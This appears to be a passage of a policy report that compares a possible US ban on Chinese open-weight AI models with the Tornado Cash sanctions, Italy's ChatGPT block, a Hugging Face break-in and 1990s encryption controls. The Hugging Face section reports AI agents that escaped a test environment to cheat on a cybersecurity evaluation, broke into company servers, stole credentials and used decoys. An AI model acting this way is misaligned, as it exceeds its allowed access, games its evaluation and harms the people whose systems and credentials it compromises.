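The two largest proposers, which together accounted for 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout, though some smaller proposers never did. None of the roughly 7,500 computers that check and store the ledger seems to have rejected such a block. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that people cooperated less the further they were from the transaction.

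They also found that blocks with Tornado Cash transactions earned lower fees, and inferred that the companies handling them acted on principle. Some may have, but including every valid transaction is the default, and refusing one takes effort. The report acknowledges that some companies may have believed the sanctions did not apply to them. The builders' reaction to the ruling suggests that legal clarity mattered a great deal.

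### How far use fell

Brownworth and colleagues counted every deposit and withdrawal in the four ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023, then compared the weekly averages before and after the sanctions. Deposits fell from 1,184 to 307 a week and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The number of new addresses depositing fell by about three quarters. Cristodaro and colleagues later extended the count to June 2025 and to two other blockchains, and their results look worse for Tornado Cash.

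| | Brownworth and colleagues | Cristodaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchains | Ethereum | Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain, Polygon |
| Data end in | December 2023 | June 2025 |
| Fall in transactions | 72% on average | More than 90% within a month |
| Money in the Ethereum pools | Recovered in all but the largest pool | Fell by over two thirds in 18 months |

Part of the difference in the third row comes from timing, since the first month was probably the worst. But Cristodaro and colleagues say that Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions. That rate would give more than 500,000 deposits over the roughly 135 weeks from January 2020 to the sanctions, while their own table counts only about 202,000 up to June 2025. The 3,800 may be a peak, and the New York figure is the better average.

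The same table casts doubt on their account of the money in the pools. Deposits minus withdrawals come to about 148,000 ether in the Ethereum pools in June 2025. They put the total before the sanctions at more than 200,000, so a lasting loss of two thirds would have left less than 70,000. A partial recovery fits these numbers better. The evidence for the recovery that Brownworth and colleagues describe also has a weakness, because their average for the earlier period includes months when the pools were new and nearly empty.

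Use of Tornado Cash fell about as steeply on the other two blockchains as on Ethereum, although those two had weaker ties to American companies. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that people often moved money through Ethereum first, and that the big wallets used the same compliance software everywhere. An American rule can therefore affect foreigners who depend on American intermediaries. If Hugging Face had to remove Qwen, a programmer in Berlin would lose that source too, but could still download it from Alibaba's own site, ModelScope.

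Neither study shows how much activity moved elsewhere. Jerry Brito of the advocacy group Coin Center told Fortune (2022) that someone would "no doubt" alter the open code and release it under a new name. Cristodaro and colleagues did not count such copies.

### Whether criminals stopped

The ledger records payments but not their purpose, so the 72% fall does not show how many criminals left. EFF cites an estimate that 23% of the money sent to mixers (services like Tornado Cash) in 2022 came from addresses linked to crime. If the same share applied to Tornado Cash transactions, about 23 of every 100 were criminal before the sanctions. Only 28 of the 100 remained afterwards, so every criminal could have stayed while most lawful users left.

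The Treasury's figure of $7 billion doesn't settle the matter either, because it seems to include nearly everything that had passed through the software, even gifts like Almeida's. The deposits in Cristodaro and colleagues' table add up to about 4.7 million ether. They would be worth $6.2 billion at roughly $1,330 each, the price in the weeks after the sanctions, though the price varied a lot.

Transactions in the first weeks after the sanctions give some evidence of who kept using the software. On the day of the announcement, 230 users withdrew 48,900 ether. By 1 October another 487 addresses had deposited about 47,000 ether, worth $62.6 million, and only 75 of them had made a deposit before the sanctions. The other 412 may have included earlier users, because people who want privacy often change addresses. The average of about $129,000 per address suggests that some of the remaining users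 had large sums to hide. DL News cites an expert who said in 2024 that illicit actors were still using the software.

In one respect, the sanctions treated lawful users more harshly than the North Korean hackers. Under guidance summarised in Willkie's *OFAC issues 4 new FAQs to address the Tornado Cash designation* (2022), an American with money in a pool had to apply to OFAC for a licence to withdraw it, though OFAC said it would generally grant one. Willett writes that the hackers, who needed no licence, were "not actually blocked from retrieving their assets".

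After the sanctions, the hackers had fewer other users' deposits to hide among. To launder 50,000 stolen ether through the largest pool, 100 ether at a time, they would have to make 500 deposits. All four pools together averaged 307 deposits a week after the sanctions, so the hackers would have to spread theirs over many weeks or risk standing out. The sanctions therefore probably made laundering slower and riskier, even if they blocked nobody.

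### The courts and the developers

Six users, including Almeida and Vitale, sued the Treasury over the sanctions. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas sided with the government in its *Order* (2023), but the appeals court reversed in November 2024. IEEPA, the emergency-powers law, lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody owns a program that nobody can change, remove or keep others from using. The ruling did not protect smart contracts that their developers could still change.

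The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its *Notice* (2025) that this left nothing for the court to decide. The users still wanted a judgment, and in April a Texas judge permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions, according to Law360's *Joseph Van Loon et al v. Department of the Treasury et al*. Cristodaro and colleagues saw no clear rebound in the three months after the delisting. Use had already been rising under the sanctions, according to Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (August 2024).

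The ruling would probably give less protection to people who use Chinese models. Moonshot AI cannot recall copies of Kimi K3 either, but it attaches a licence to the weights and asks large hosts for a share of their revenue, so a court could easily find that Moonshot has an interest in property. The decision also binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

Prosecutors could still charge the people who wrote the software, but the cases did not stop the pools from running. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering in a case involving $1.2 billion of cryptocurrency (Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*). The court later let him leave prison while he worked on his appeal (Cointelegraph's *Tornado Cash dev gets Dutch court nod to leave prison amid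 appeal*). American prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov with running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, among other offences (Willkie, 2025). In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting charge but could not agree on the charges of laundering and sanctions violations. Semenov, a Russian citizen, stayed on the sanctions list after the software came off it (the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*).

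### What AI hosts could detect

Companies that supply open-weight models have roughly similar positions to the companies around Tornado Cash, but they differ widely in what they can see.

| Who supplies the model or machine | Nearest counterpart in the Tornado Cash case | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Download site | GitHub | The file and the accounts that upload or download it, but not later use |
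| Company that runs models for customers | The website and wallet makers | The weights it loads and the prompts it receives |
| Company that rents out machines | Companies running Ethereum computers for others | The customer, payment, hardware and amount of traffic, but usually not the model |
| Nobody, because the user owns the machine | A user's own Ethereum computer | Nothing |

A download site can easily find exact copies of a banned model by calculating a short fingerprint from each file and looking for matches. Changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so this check would miss a renamed derivative. To find derivatives, the site would have to compare the weights themselves, which works less well for merged models than for lightly retrained ones.

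Such a test would also make mistakes. Suppose a site screens two million models, including 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, with a test that finds 95% of the derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of everything else (both rates are invented). It would find 95,000 derivatives, miss 5,000 and flag 19,000 unrelated models. Checking all 114,000 flagged models by hand would be expensive, and the site earns little from any one of them. Given GitHub's example, the site would probably delete them all.

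A company that runs a ready-made Qwen service knows what it is running because it chose the model. If a customer uploads a renamed derivative, the company holds the weights and can compare them with Qwen's. It can also read the prompts, unless it has promised not to, so it may notice a customer using the model for fraud. A host that rents out bare machines has a much harder time identifying the model. It might see a customer hire eight B300 accelerators for a month and copy 1.56 terabytes onto them, which is consistent with Kimi K3 but also with a legal model of the same size. The host could look at the customer's disks if they aren't encrypted, but business customers expect it not to, and some recent accelerators can encrypt the data in their memory as well.

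A government could require these hosts to ask customers which models they run. An honest company would answer if it knew, but a criminal gang would lie, and the host would rarely find out.

### Where the comparison fails

Someone who uses Tornado Cash needs other people's help every time, because a payment doesn't take effect until they add it to the shared ledger. A block builder that has handled a user's earlier payments can still refuse the next one. By contrast, someone who runs an open-weight model needs a download site only once, to get the weights.

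Tornado Cash also hides its users less well when people leave, since each user hides among the others. This helps explain why pressure on American companies had such a large effect, because each group that left gave the next a reason to leave. A model's answers, however, do not depend on how many people use it. If a ban persuaded every American company to drop Kimi K3, the model would be just as useful to a criminal who kept a copy, though fewer people might write software for it or publish improvements to it.

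The public ledger made enforcement easier as well. An exchange could see that money had come from a sanctioned pool and refuse it, and economists could count every transaction. An email or program generated with Qwen carries no reliable mark of its origin, so recipients usually can't refuse it because it came from Qwen. The government would also have trouble measuring whether its ban worked.

In one way, though, hosts have more power over large models than anyone had over Tornado Cash. A person can send a request to a smart contract from an old laptop, but most small firms need a host to run Kimi K3.

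## Researchers and security teams: Italy's ChatGPT block and the Hugging Face break-in

Like small firms, most university groups need a hosting provider to run the largest models, and they are more likely than most users to give up a model when a government tells them to. Nobody has measured how much a ban on open weights would harm them. The closest evidence comes from Italy, where people lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023 and economists could track programmers' output in public records.

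### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of personal data. Its president issued the order alone because the matter was urgent, and the authority ratified it on 8 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Garante objected that OpenAI gave people too little information and lacked a sufficient legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* explains. The order bound OpenAI and did not forbid Italians to use ChatGPT. OpenAI then blocked users in Italy itself, according to IRIS Merlin, a database of European media law.

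The Garante gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet its conditions. Blitz Quotidiano reports that OpenAI added an online form for opting out of data processing and a fuller privacy policy that people could read before registering, and that ChatGPT returned two days early. The block ended quickly because OpenAI could make the changes the Garante wanted, whereas Moonshot AI could do little about an American objection to its being Chinese.

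*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, looking mainly at releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release fell by about half on the first two working days of the block and then recovered. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only about 2.4% of these users published a release on a typical day and broader measures of their activity showed no clear change.

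The economists' revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky 2024), replaced that result. It followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days before the block began with the four after. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", meaning a reported bug or request. But less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT made programming mistakes that beginners failed to notice, but they can't rule out that it simply distracted them.

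Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same block over four months, using data on 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced code output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Less experienced developers lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to judge software work, which moves in cycles of design, coding and testing. In Kreitmeir and Raschky's study, the beginners' gain was already shrinking by the end of the week, so both results could be right if a brief improvement was followed by a longer loss.

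The longer study is the better guide to the effects of a lasting ban. The 6.4% drop it found is an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of them used it and the rest were unaffected, the users' output fell by about 19%. They still had other AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot and Claude, so the study measures the effect of losing one product while competitors remained available.

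Some Italians looked for ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that Google searches about VPNs, which can make a connection appear to come from another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index on the first working day after the block. Over the week, use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides its users' location, rose by about 9%. Neither figure measures how many developers regained access to ChatGPT. Many employers forbid such tools on work machines, so getting around the block was probably easier at home.

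### Blocking a website and banning a file

OpenAI could cut off Italy because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, and Italians who evaded the block with VPNs still depended on those servers. A researcher's copy of Qwen on a university machine would keep working after a ban, without a VPN, until the researcher decided to obey. But the researcher could be in a worse legal position than the Italians with VPNs, because the Garante's order put no obligations on users.

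Researchers may also find a model harder to replace than a chatbot. A programmer who loses ChatGPT can switch to Claude that afternoon, but a doctoral student who has spent a year studying the calculations inside one version of Qwen would have to start again on another model. If the ban stopped only new downloads, the student could finish the project, and the ban would hinder research more gradually, as new Chinese models came out that researchers couldn't download.

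### How Hugging Face used GLM 5.2

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the agents were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers, then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

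The security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Most of the agents' actions had failed, according to Fortune (2026), and some were decoys, so the team had to find the few that mattered. It first sent the material to closed models through commercial APIs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands.

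The team then ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines. Agents using the model went through the full log, reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the intruders had touched, separated real damage from decoys, and extracted traces of the attack that the team could look for elsewhere. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. That is an estimate, not a timed comparison, but it is plausible, since five people spending one minute per event would need about seven working days just to read the log. Self-hosting also kept the credentials in the log inside the company.

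Hugging Face does not mention trying an American open-weight model, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released on 4 June according to The AI Bench (2026), was a serious candidate. It has about 550 billion parameters, so at 4 bits each its weights take up 275 GB and would fit on two B300 accelerators. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model* reports that it scored 48 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, compared with 54 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and 61 for the best closed model. The index doesn't show whether Nemotron would have refused to analyze attack code or how well it could have analyzed it. If it had refused, the team could have retrained it, but that would have added work during a break-in. A ban on Chinese models would probably have slowed Hugging Face's response but not prevented it.

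A defender who had to replace GLM 5.2 today would be in a similar position, since Chinese open models were still ahead in the ranking the House committees cited in November. Closed models could become a better substitute if their developers made exceptions for defenders. Uren notes that Anthropic and OpenAI already give leading security firms and researchers access to advanced cyber models to look for bugs. But a company under attack would still have to send its stolen credentials to an outsider. In July, Hugging Face might have sent its credentials to OpenAI without knowing that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack.

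Hugging Face advised other defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves, though it stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. A ban would interfere most with this preparation, because a company that is not under attack will ask its lawyers before choosing software.

### How much research uses Chinese models

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific papers for the names of language models. Software then removed papers that only mentioned a model or used one only to polish the text, leaving 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a model in their research. In the first half of 2026, Qwen appeared in 21,555 of 45,125 such papers, or nearly half.

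Dunivin groups all versions of a model into a family and treats papers that use one family separately from those that use several.

| Model family | Developer | Share of papers using one family, 2026 | Share of papers using several, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | OpenAI | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | Meta | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
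| Gemma | Google | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 0.1% | 4.8% |

The papers that use only one model family are better evidence of what researchers depend on. Many of the others compare models and may include Qwen only because readers expect to see it.

These are worldwide figures, and Chinese scientists account for much of Qwen's share. Dunivin estimates that among 2026 papers that used only one model family, 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Another 18.5% of the papers with no visible link used an open-weight model from elsewhere. The 9.2% is rough because the authors' countries were unknown for about 60% of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen alone. It also covers everywhere outside China, not just the United States.

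The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that WIRED examined more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found Qwen in more than 60 by US authors. Together, the two sources suggest that a ban would disrupt a minority of American projects. It would affect comparisons of models more widely, because a comparison of open models without Qwen would omit the one that other scientists use most.

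Dunivin does not count AI safety research separately. Safety researchers probably need open weights more than most scientists do, because they often have to change a model or examine its internal computations, and an API gives them only the model's answers.

### Why universities would obey

Scientists cannot repeat an experiment unless they know which model it used, so papers usually name the model. An enforcement agency could look for violations cheaply by running software like Dunivin's every month and checking the flagged papers by hand. In tests, Dunivin's software was right 89% of the time about whether a paper had used a model or only mentioned it. In Becker's formula, *p* would be close to 1 for anyone who published work that used a banned model.

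The university would also bear most of the penalty for using a banned model, while the researcher would get most of the benefit. Suppose the model is worth $50,000 a year to a professor whose university receives $300 million in federal grants (both numbers are invented). If the university's legal office sees a 1% chance of losing a tenth of the grants, the expected loss is $300,000. The office will tell the professor to stop using the model, and may do so even when the rule is unclear.

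NeurIPS over-complied in this way in March 2026, when it announced that it would refuse papers from institutions under US sanctions. The policy affected several Chinese technology companies and led to calls for a boycott (Caixin Global, 2026). NeurIPS reversed it four days later, explaining that it had linked to a government search tool covering many more restrictions than it had to follow, and blaming a misunderstanding with its lawyers (NeurIPS, 2026). According to NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, however, American law treats peer review and publishing as services, which the conference may not provide to anyone on the main sanctions list.

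The Wire China (2026) reported in April that CAST, an influential Chinese scientific association, would still not count NeurIPS 2026 papers when assessing scientists' work, despite the apology.

Company security teams publish much less than universities, so a government would have more trouble detecting what they run. Hugging Face named GLM 5.2 voluntarily. A team responding to an attack might well use a banned model if it had one, but a cautious company would have kept banned models off its machines.

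### What a research exemption would need

Suppose Congress banned Chinese models but exempted research, and a university group wanted to search Kimi K3 for backdoors. The exemption would have to let a cloud company run the model for the group. The group would also want to retrain the model to see whether a suspected backdoor survived, and to publish the altered weights so others could check the result. If the law exempted only "use", the university's lawyers might forbid publication, despite any right researchers may have to publish code.

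A law that exempts researchers would also have to define who counts as one. An exemption for universities alone would leave out Hugging Face's security team and the independent developer who recognised the Moonshot AI model inside Cursor. If anyone could claim the exemption, Airbnb might qualify by calling its customer assistant an experiment. Lawmakers could instead exempt specific activities, such as studying a model or investigating an attack, provided the model runs on machines that serve no customers. Criminals could falsely claim this exemption, but they can already use the model file without one.

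Defenders would need permission to use banned models before an attack begins. The DHS order requires an agency to apply in writing to keep DeepSeek, and that could take longer than the weekend in which intruders spread through Hugging Face's systems. The government would also have to publish the exemption together with the ban, or hosts might delete models before the exemption appeared, as GitHub did with the Tornado Cash code.

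### What American models can and cannot replace

Without an exemption, Americans would find it harder to learn what is wrong with the models they had banned. CrowdStrike could not have found the flaws in the code DeepSeek-R1 writes without using the model. Researchers could do some of this work through an API, if the ban allowed it, but they need the weights to test how easily someone can train a model's safeguards away. Independent tests also check developers' claims. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) cites CAISI's finding that many leading models perform differently in independent tests than in their developers' reports. Researchers in Britain or Estonia could still test Chinese models, but Americans would depend on what those researchers chose to study and publish.

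American models can fill much of the gap for research that only needs a capable open model. A political scientist sorting 10,000 newspaper articles by topic will hardly notice a difference of six points on a general index. Nemotron 3 Ultra is better than most Chinese models for some purposes, because Nvidia publishes its training data and methods as well as its weights. A researcher can search that data to check whether the model had already seen a test question. NVIDIA's *How Open Models Are Driving AI Research* (2026) counts 145 papers at this year's International Conference on Machine Learning that build on Nemotron models or datasets. Nvidia has an interest in a high count, and some of those papers may have used only the datasets.

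Smaller labs would have worse options. Nemotron 3 Ultra is too large for an ordinary desktop computer, and the smaller American models scored much lower on the June index, with 39 for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Research on how well open models can hack would suffer more, because it needs the strongest models attackers can get. No American model can replace Qwen in a study of Qwen's flaws or in an attempt to replicate an experiment on Qwen.

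## Publishers: encryption controls in the United States and France

In the 1990s, the United States and France both restricted encryption software, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States restricted exports but let people within the country use any encryption they liked. France restricted domestic use as well. An American ban on Chinese models would be more like the French rules, because it would limit domestic use.

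Many people in France ignored the rules, and the government dropped them between 1999 and 2004. The American controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary software for some years. They also left Americans with weaker software, and some of its weaknesses were still causing security problems in 2015.

### What American exporters had to do

*Export Controls* (1996), part of a study by the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, describes the controls as they stood shortly before the government relaxed them. American law put encryption on the munitions list, alongside weapons. Companies needed State Department approval to export encryption products. The department had no deadline for deciding and sometimes kept its reasons secret, and no court could review a refusal.

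Companies could avoid most of this by weakening the encryption in their products. If mass-market software used one of two approved methods with a key of 40 bits or fewer, it moved to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses, and the government reviewed it only once. Banks could get strong encryption for money transactions, and American firms could usually get a licence to use it in their own foreign offices.

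An encryption key is a secret number, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. With 40 bits there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one in eight days, using an $83,000 graphics computer that tested 830,000 keys a second. Testing all of them would have taken

2⁴⁰ ÷ 830,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds,

or about 15 days. At the same speed, a 56-bit key could have taken 2¹⁶ times as long, which is about 2,750 years.

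Netscape offered two versions of its web browser, the leading one at the time. The version on its website had 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it. The boxed version sold in American shops had 128-bit encryption. No law stopped Americans from using the strong version, but far more of them had the weak one because downloading was so much easier. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, and the National Research Council expected many of them not to bother.

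Writing a second version of a program cost little, but the company then had to market, support and maintain both. About half of American technology companies' sales were abroad, so they could rarely drop foreign customers. Many companies therefore sold everyone the version that would pass the export review. A software vendor would be making a similar choice if its federal contracts led it to drop DeepSeek for all its customers.

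Some companies gave up more than the rules required. One removed all cryptography from a product, including identity-checking functions that it could have exported freely. The council thought that small firms without lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out. The rules could also hurt American firms abroad. Intruders copied files from a multinational's support office in China, and encryption would have limited the damage. The company had struggled to install encryption there because a Chinese firm owned the site, so the usual allowance for American-controlled offices did not clearly apply.

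American exporters also faced stricter rules than many of their competitors. In 1991 COCOM, a group of 17 countries that coordinated their export controls, decided to allow exports of mass-market encryption software. According to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* (2005), most members followed that decision, but the United States kept its own rules.

### PGP and the printed book

Philip Zimmermann, an American software engineer, wrote a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it to friends. In June 1991 someone posted it to Usenet, an online network of discussion groups, where people in other countries could copy it. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that Zimmermann always denied putting it on the internet. His lawyer told The Irish Times (*Zimmermann case dropped*) that Zimmermann had never intentionally exported it. Arthur wrote in The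 Independent that exporting such a program without a licence carried a sentence of up to 51 months in prison.

Prosecutors investigated for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. Meanwhile, PGP had spread around the world. One American had faced possible prison, but the investigation had no effect on the copies abroad.

If an American uploaded an encryption program to an American website and a foreigner downloaded it, either the upload or the download could have been the illegal export. The National Research Council found no formal document that settled the question. A State Department letter of March 1994 suggested that a website could comply by keeping the program in a directory whose name changed every few minutes. The site would display the current name in a public file, which foreigners could also read, with a notice that the software was for Americans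 and Canadians only.

In 1994 US officials decided that anyone could export a textbook containing complete encryption programs, but that a diskette with the same programs needed a licence. Philip Karn, a network engineer, had requested both rulings to test the regulations. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's human-readable source code as a book. The blog phreak-fm (2026) says that a reader abroad could buy the book, scan it and have working code within hours. Correcting the scanning errors may well have taken longer, but a few volunteers could do it, and everyone else could then copy the result.

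### What French law forbade

France had treated encryption equipment as a weapon of war since 1939, so companies and individuals could use it only if the government made an exception. A law of December 1990 took most encryption off the list of weapons but still regulated "the supply, export, or use" of it, in the translation that Uszynski (1994) posted to a mailing list. Products that only confirmed who had sent a message, or that nobody had altered it, needed a declaration to the government, while anything that kept a message secret needed the prime minister's permission. France then loosened its rules on encryption for secrecy in stages (Barel, 2007, *Confidentialité et cryptographie en entreprise*).

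| Rules from | Who could use encryption to keep messages secret |
|---|---|
| 1939 | Only people with a government exemption |
| 1990 | Only people with the prime minister's permission |
| 1998, under a law of 1996 | Anyone with a key of 40 bits or fewer, or a key held by an approved third party; others needed permission |
| March 1999 | Private individuals with keys of up to 128 bits, and businesses if the supplier had declared the product |
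| 2004 | Anyone |

The 1996 law centered on the approved third parties. Users could have strong encryption if they left a copy of their key with one of these companies, which would hand it to the police or the courts on request. The government took two years to publish the detailed rules. France's telecommunications regulator complained that nobody had studied whether such companies could survive as businesses. Barel cites a commentator who called France the first and only country with such a system. In January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that the government would let people use encryption freely and make key storage voluntary.

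### Who asked for permission, and who did not

Suppliers could apply for permission to supply a product, but very little is known about how many did. In February 1999 the deputy Olivier de Chazeaux asked the government whether it had to publish its decisions (*Question écrite n° 25101*). The government replied in May 2000 that it did not, and that officials handled the files as defence secrets. One permission became public because a civil liberties group welcomed it in a press release, *Cryptographie* (2002). According to the release, the government had authorised the French chapter of the Free Software Foundation Europe to supply, import, export and use GnuPG, a free program similar to PGP. By then GnuPG had been available online for about three years.

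Barel estimates that the technical file for an application could take a specialist engineer several weeks, because it had to include a mathematical description of the encryption and a full account of how the product handled keys. Even a simple declaration needed the same file. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 7158*, the deputy Yann Galut complained in 1997 that the rules on 40-bit products caused extra costs and delays for software companies and left French firms exposed to industrial espionage. He also argued that the restriction had no security benefit, because French intelligence could already read 40-bit messages in real time.

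In another reply to de Chazeaux, *Question écrite n° 25103*, the government said that after March 1999 anyone using an encryption product for work had to verify that its supplier had declared it, but private individuals using the same product did not.

In November 1998, the French deputy Patrice Martin-Lalande wrote in *Question écrite n° 21359* that many companies in the market appeared to ignore the encryption rules completely, and that unapproved products, often of uncertain quality, were spreading quickly, even among the general public. This was his impression, not a survey finding, and he was arguing for looser rules, but the government's reply did not dispute his account.

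According to Barel, breaking the 1990 law carried a fine of 6,000 to 500,000 francs, one to three months in prison, or both. Neither Barel's history of the law nor the ministers' replies mention anyone punished for using unauthorised encryption. These sources may leave out some cases, but a minister defending the law would probably have mentioned frequent prosecutions.

Michel Terrot, in *Question écrite n° 40077*, made the main argument against the law in 1996. A drug trafficker or terrorist already risked a long sentence, so a small additional penalty for encryption would not matter to them, while honest internet users could not legally publish the PGP keys that others needed to write to them in secret. The minister did not explain why a trafficker would ask for permission to use encryption, but replied that the new law made encryption much easier to use and that secrecy software outside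 its procedures would stay forbidden without individual permission.

### What the counts of foreign products measure

Critics of the American controls argued that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products made outside the United States, in 35 countries. They concluded that the controls had done nothing to reduce the availability of encryption abroad and had put American companies at a disadvantage.

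Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. They asked readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter for suggestions, searched app stores and other websites, and found 865 products, 546 of them foreign. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source. Both 546 and the earlier count of 805 are minimums, so the fall doesn't mean that encryption had become harder to get. Schneier and colleagues think one reason for the fall is that people no longer need a local product when they can download software from anywhere.

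The survey also describes what happened after the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014. Other people continued it in at least three versions, based in France, Germany and Tanzania. Developers of Qwen derivatives could do the same if Alibaba stopped publishing its models, although they would need far more computing power to make large improvements.

These counts show what people could get, but little about what they used or how good it was. The National Research Council read the brochures and manuals of some foreign products and found basic mistakes. One British product accepted one-character keys, recommended at least six characters, and did not distinguish capitals from small letters. Six characters drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits give 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible keys. A computer testing 830,000 keys a second would try them all in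 about 44 minutes. The council did not think American products were better on average, and in 2016 Schneier and colleagues found no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products. Buyers in either country had trouble telling a good product from a bad one.

Schneier and colleagues argued against a newer proposal that would have required American companies to build in a way for the police to read encrypted data. They concede that weak products would help the police catch some criminals, who would not know about the weakness or would be too lazy to switch. But they expect the police to catch most of these criminals anyway, because careless people make other mistakes. That is plausible, but much of the argument depends on how many criminals are careless, and the survey has no evidence on that.

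### What the controls cost American companies

Software and computer companies wanted the government to relax the controls, and their trade associations published most of the estimates of lost business. The National Research Council collected these estimates.

| Organisation behind the estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a National Computer Security Association survey | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
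| Business Software Alliance | $6–9 billion | American companies' revenue "at risk" in 1993 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3–6 billion | Yearly sales of encryption products exposed in 2000 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $30–60 billion | Yearly sales of the computer systems sold with them |

The highest figure is 375 times the lowest, largely because the figures measure different things. When a foreign bank chose a German computer system over an American one with weak encryption, the American company might have lost the price of the encryption or the price of the whole system. It might also have lost nothing, if the bank would have chosen the German system for its price anyway. The council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It considered a few hundred million dollars a year a reasonable minimum and expected that figure to grow.

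Estimates of what a ban on Chinese models would cost will have the same problem. A start-up that gives up Kimi K3 loses at least the difference in price between K3 and its replacement. If the higher price forces it to cancel a product, its loss could be much larger, but nobody can be sure the product would have succeeded.

### The case that the controls worked for a time

American intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually make it harder to intercept foreign messages, but according to the National Research Council, they wanted to delay this. They also used licence applications to find out what companies were developing and to influence it.

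The council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. More than half of all information technology sales came from the United States, and the controls kept strong encryption out of most of the products it exported. Foreign companies sold many separate encryption programs, but a study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. A clerk in a foreign ministry who wrote letters in an American word processor was unlikely to find, install and learn a separate program, which would have left many letters unencrypted.

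The length of the delay is uncertain. Few Americans used encryption either, although they were free to, so the controls can't be the only reason it was rare abroad. The council thought a general lack of concern about security was probably part of the reason. Major powers made their own encryption, as the United States did, and the controls did not affect what they used. Some companies also found legal ways around the rules. An American company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add the encryption and resell the product.

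Still, the argument for delay is stronger than the product counts suggest, because most people use whatever comes with their software. That habit helped an intelligence agency, which can learn a lot from careless officials. A rule that stopped American cloud companies from offering Chinese models could affect ordinary companies in the same way, since many would accept another model their provider offered.

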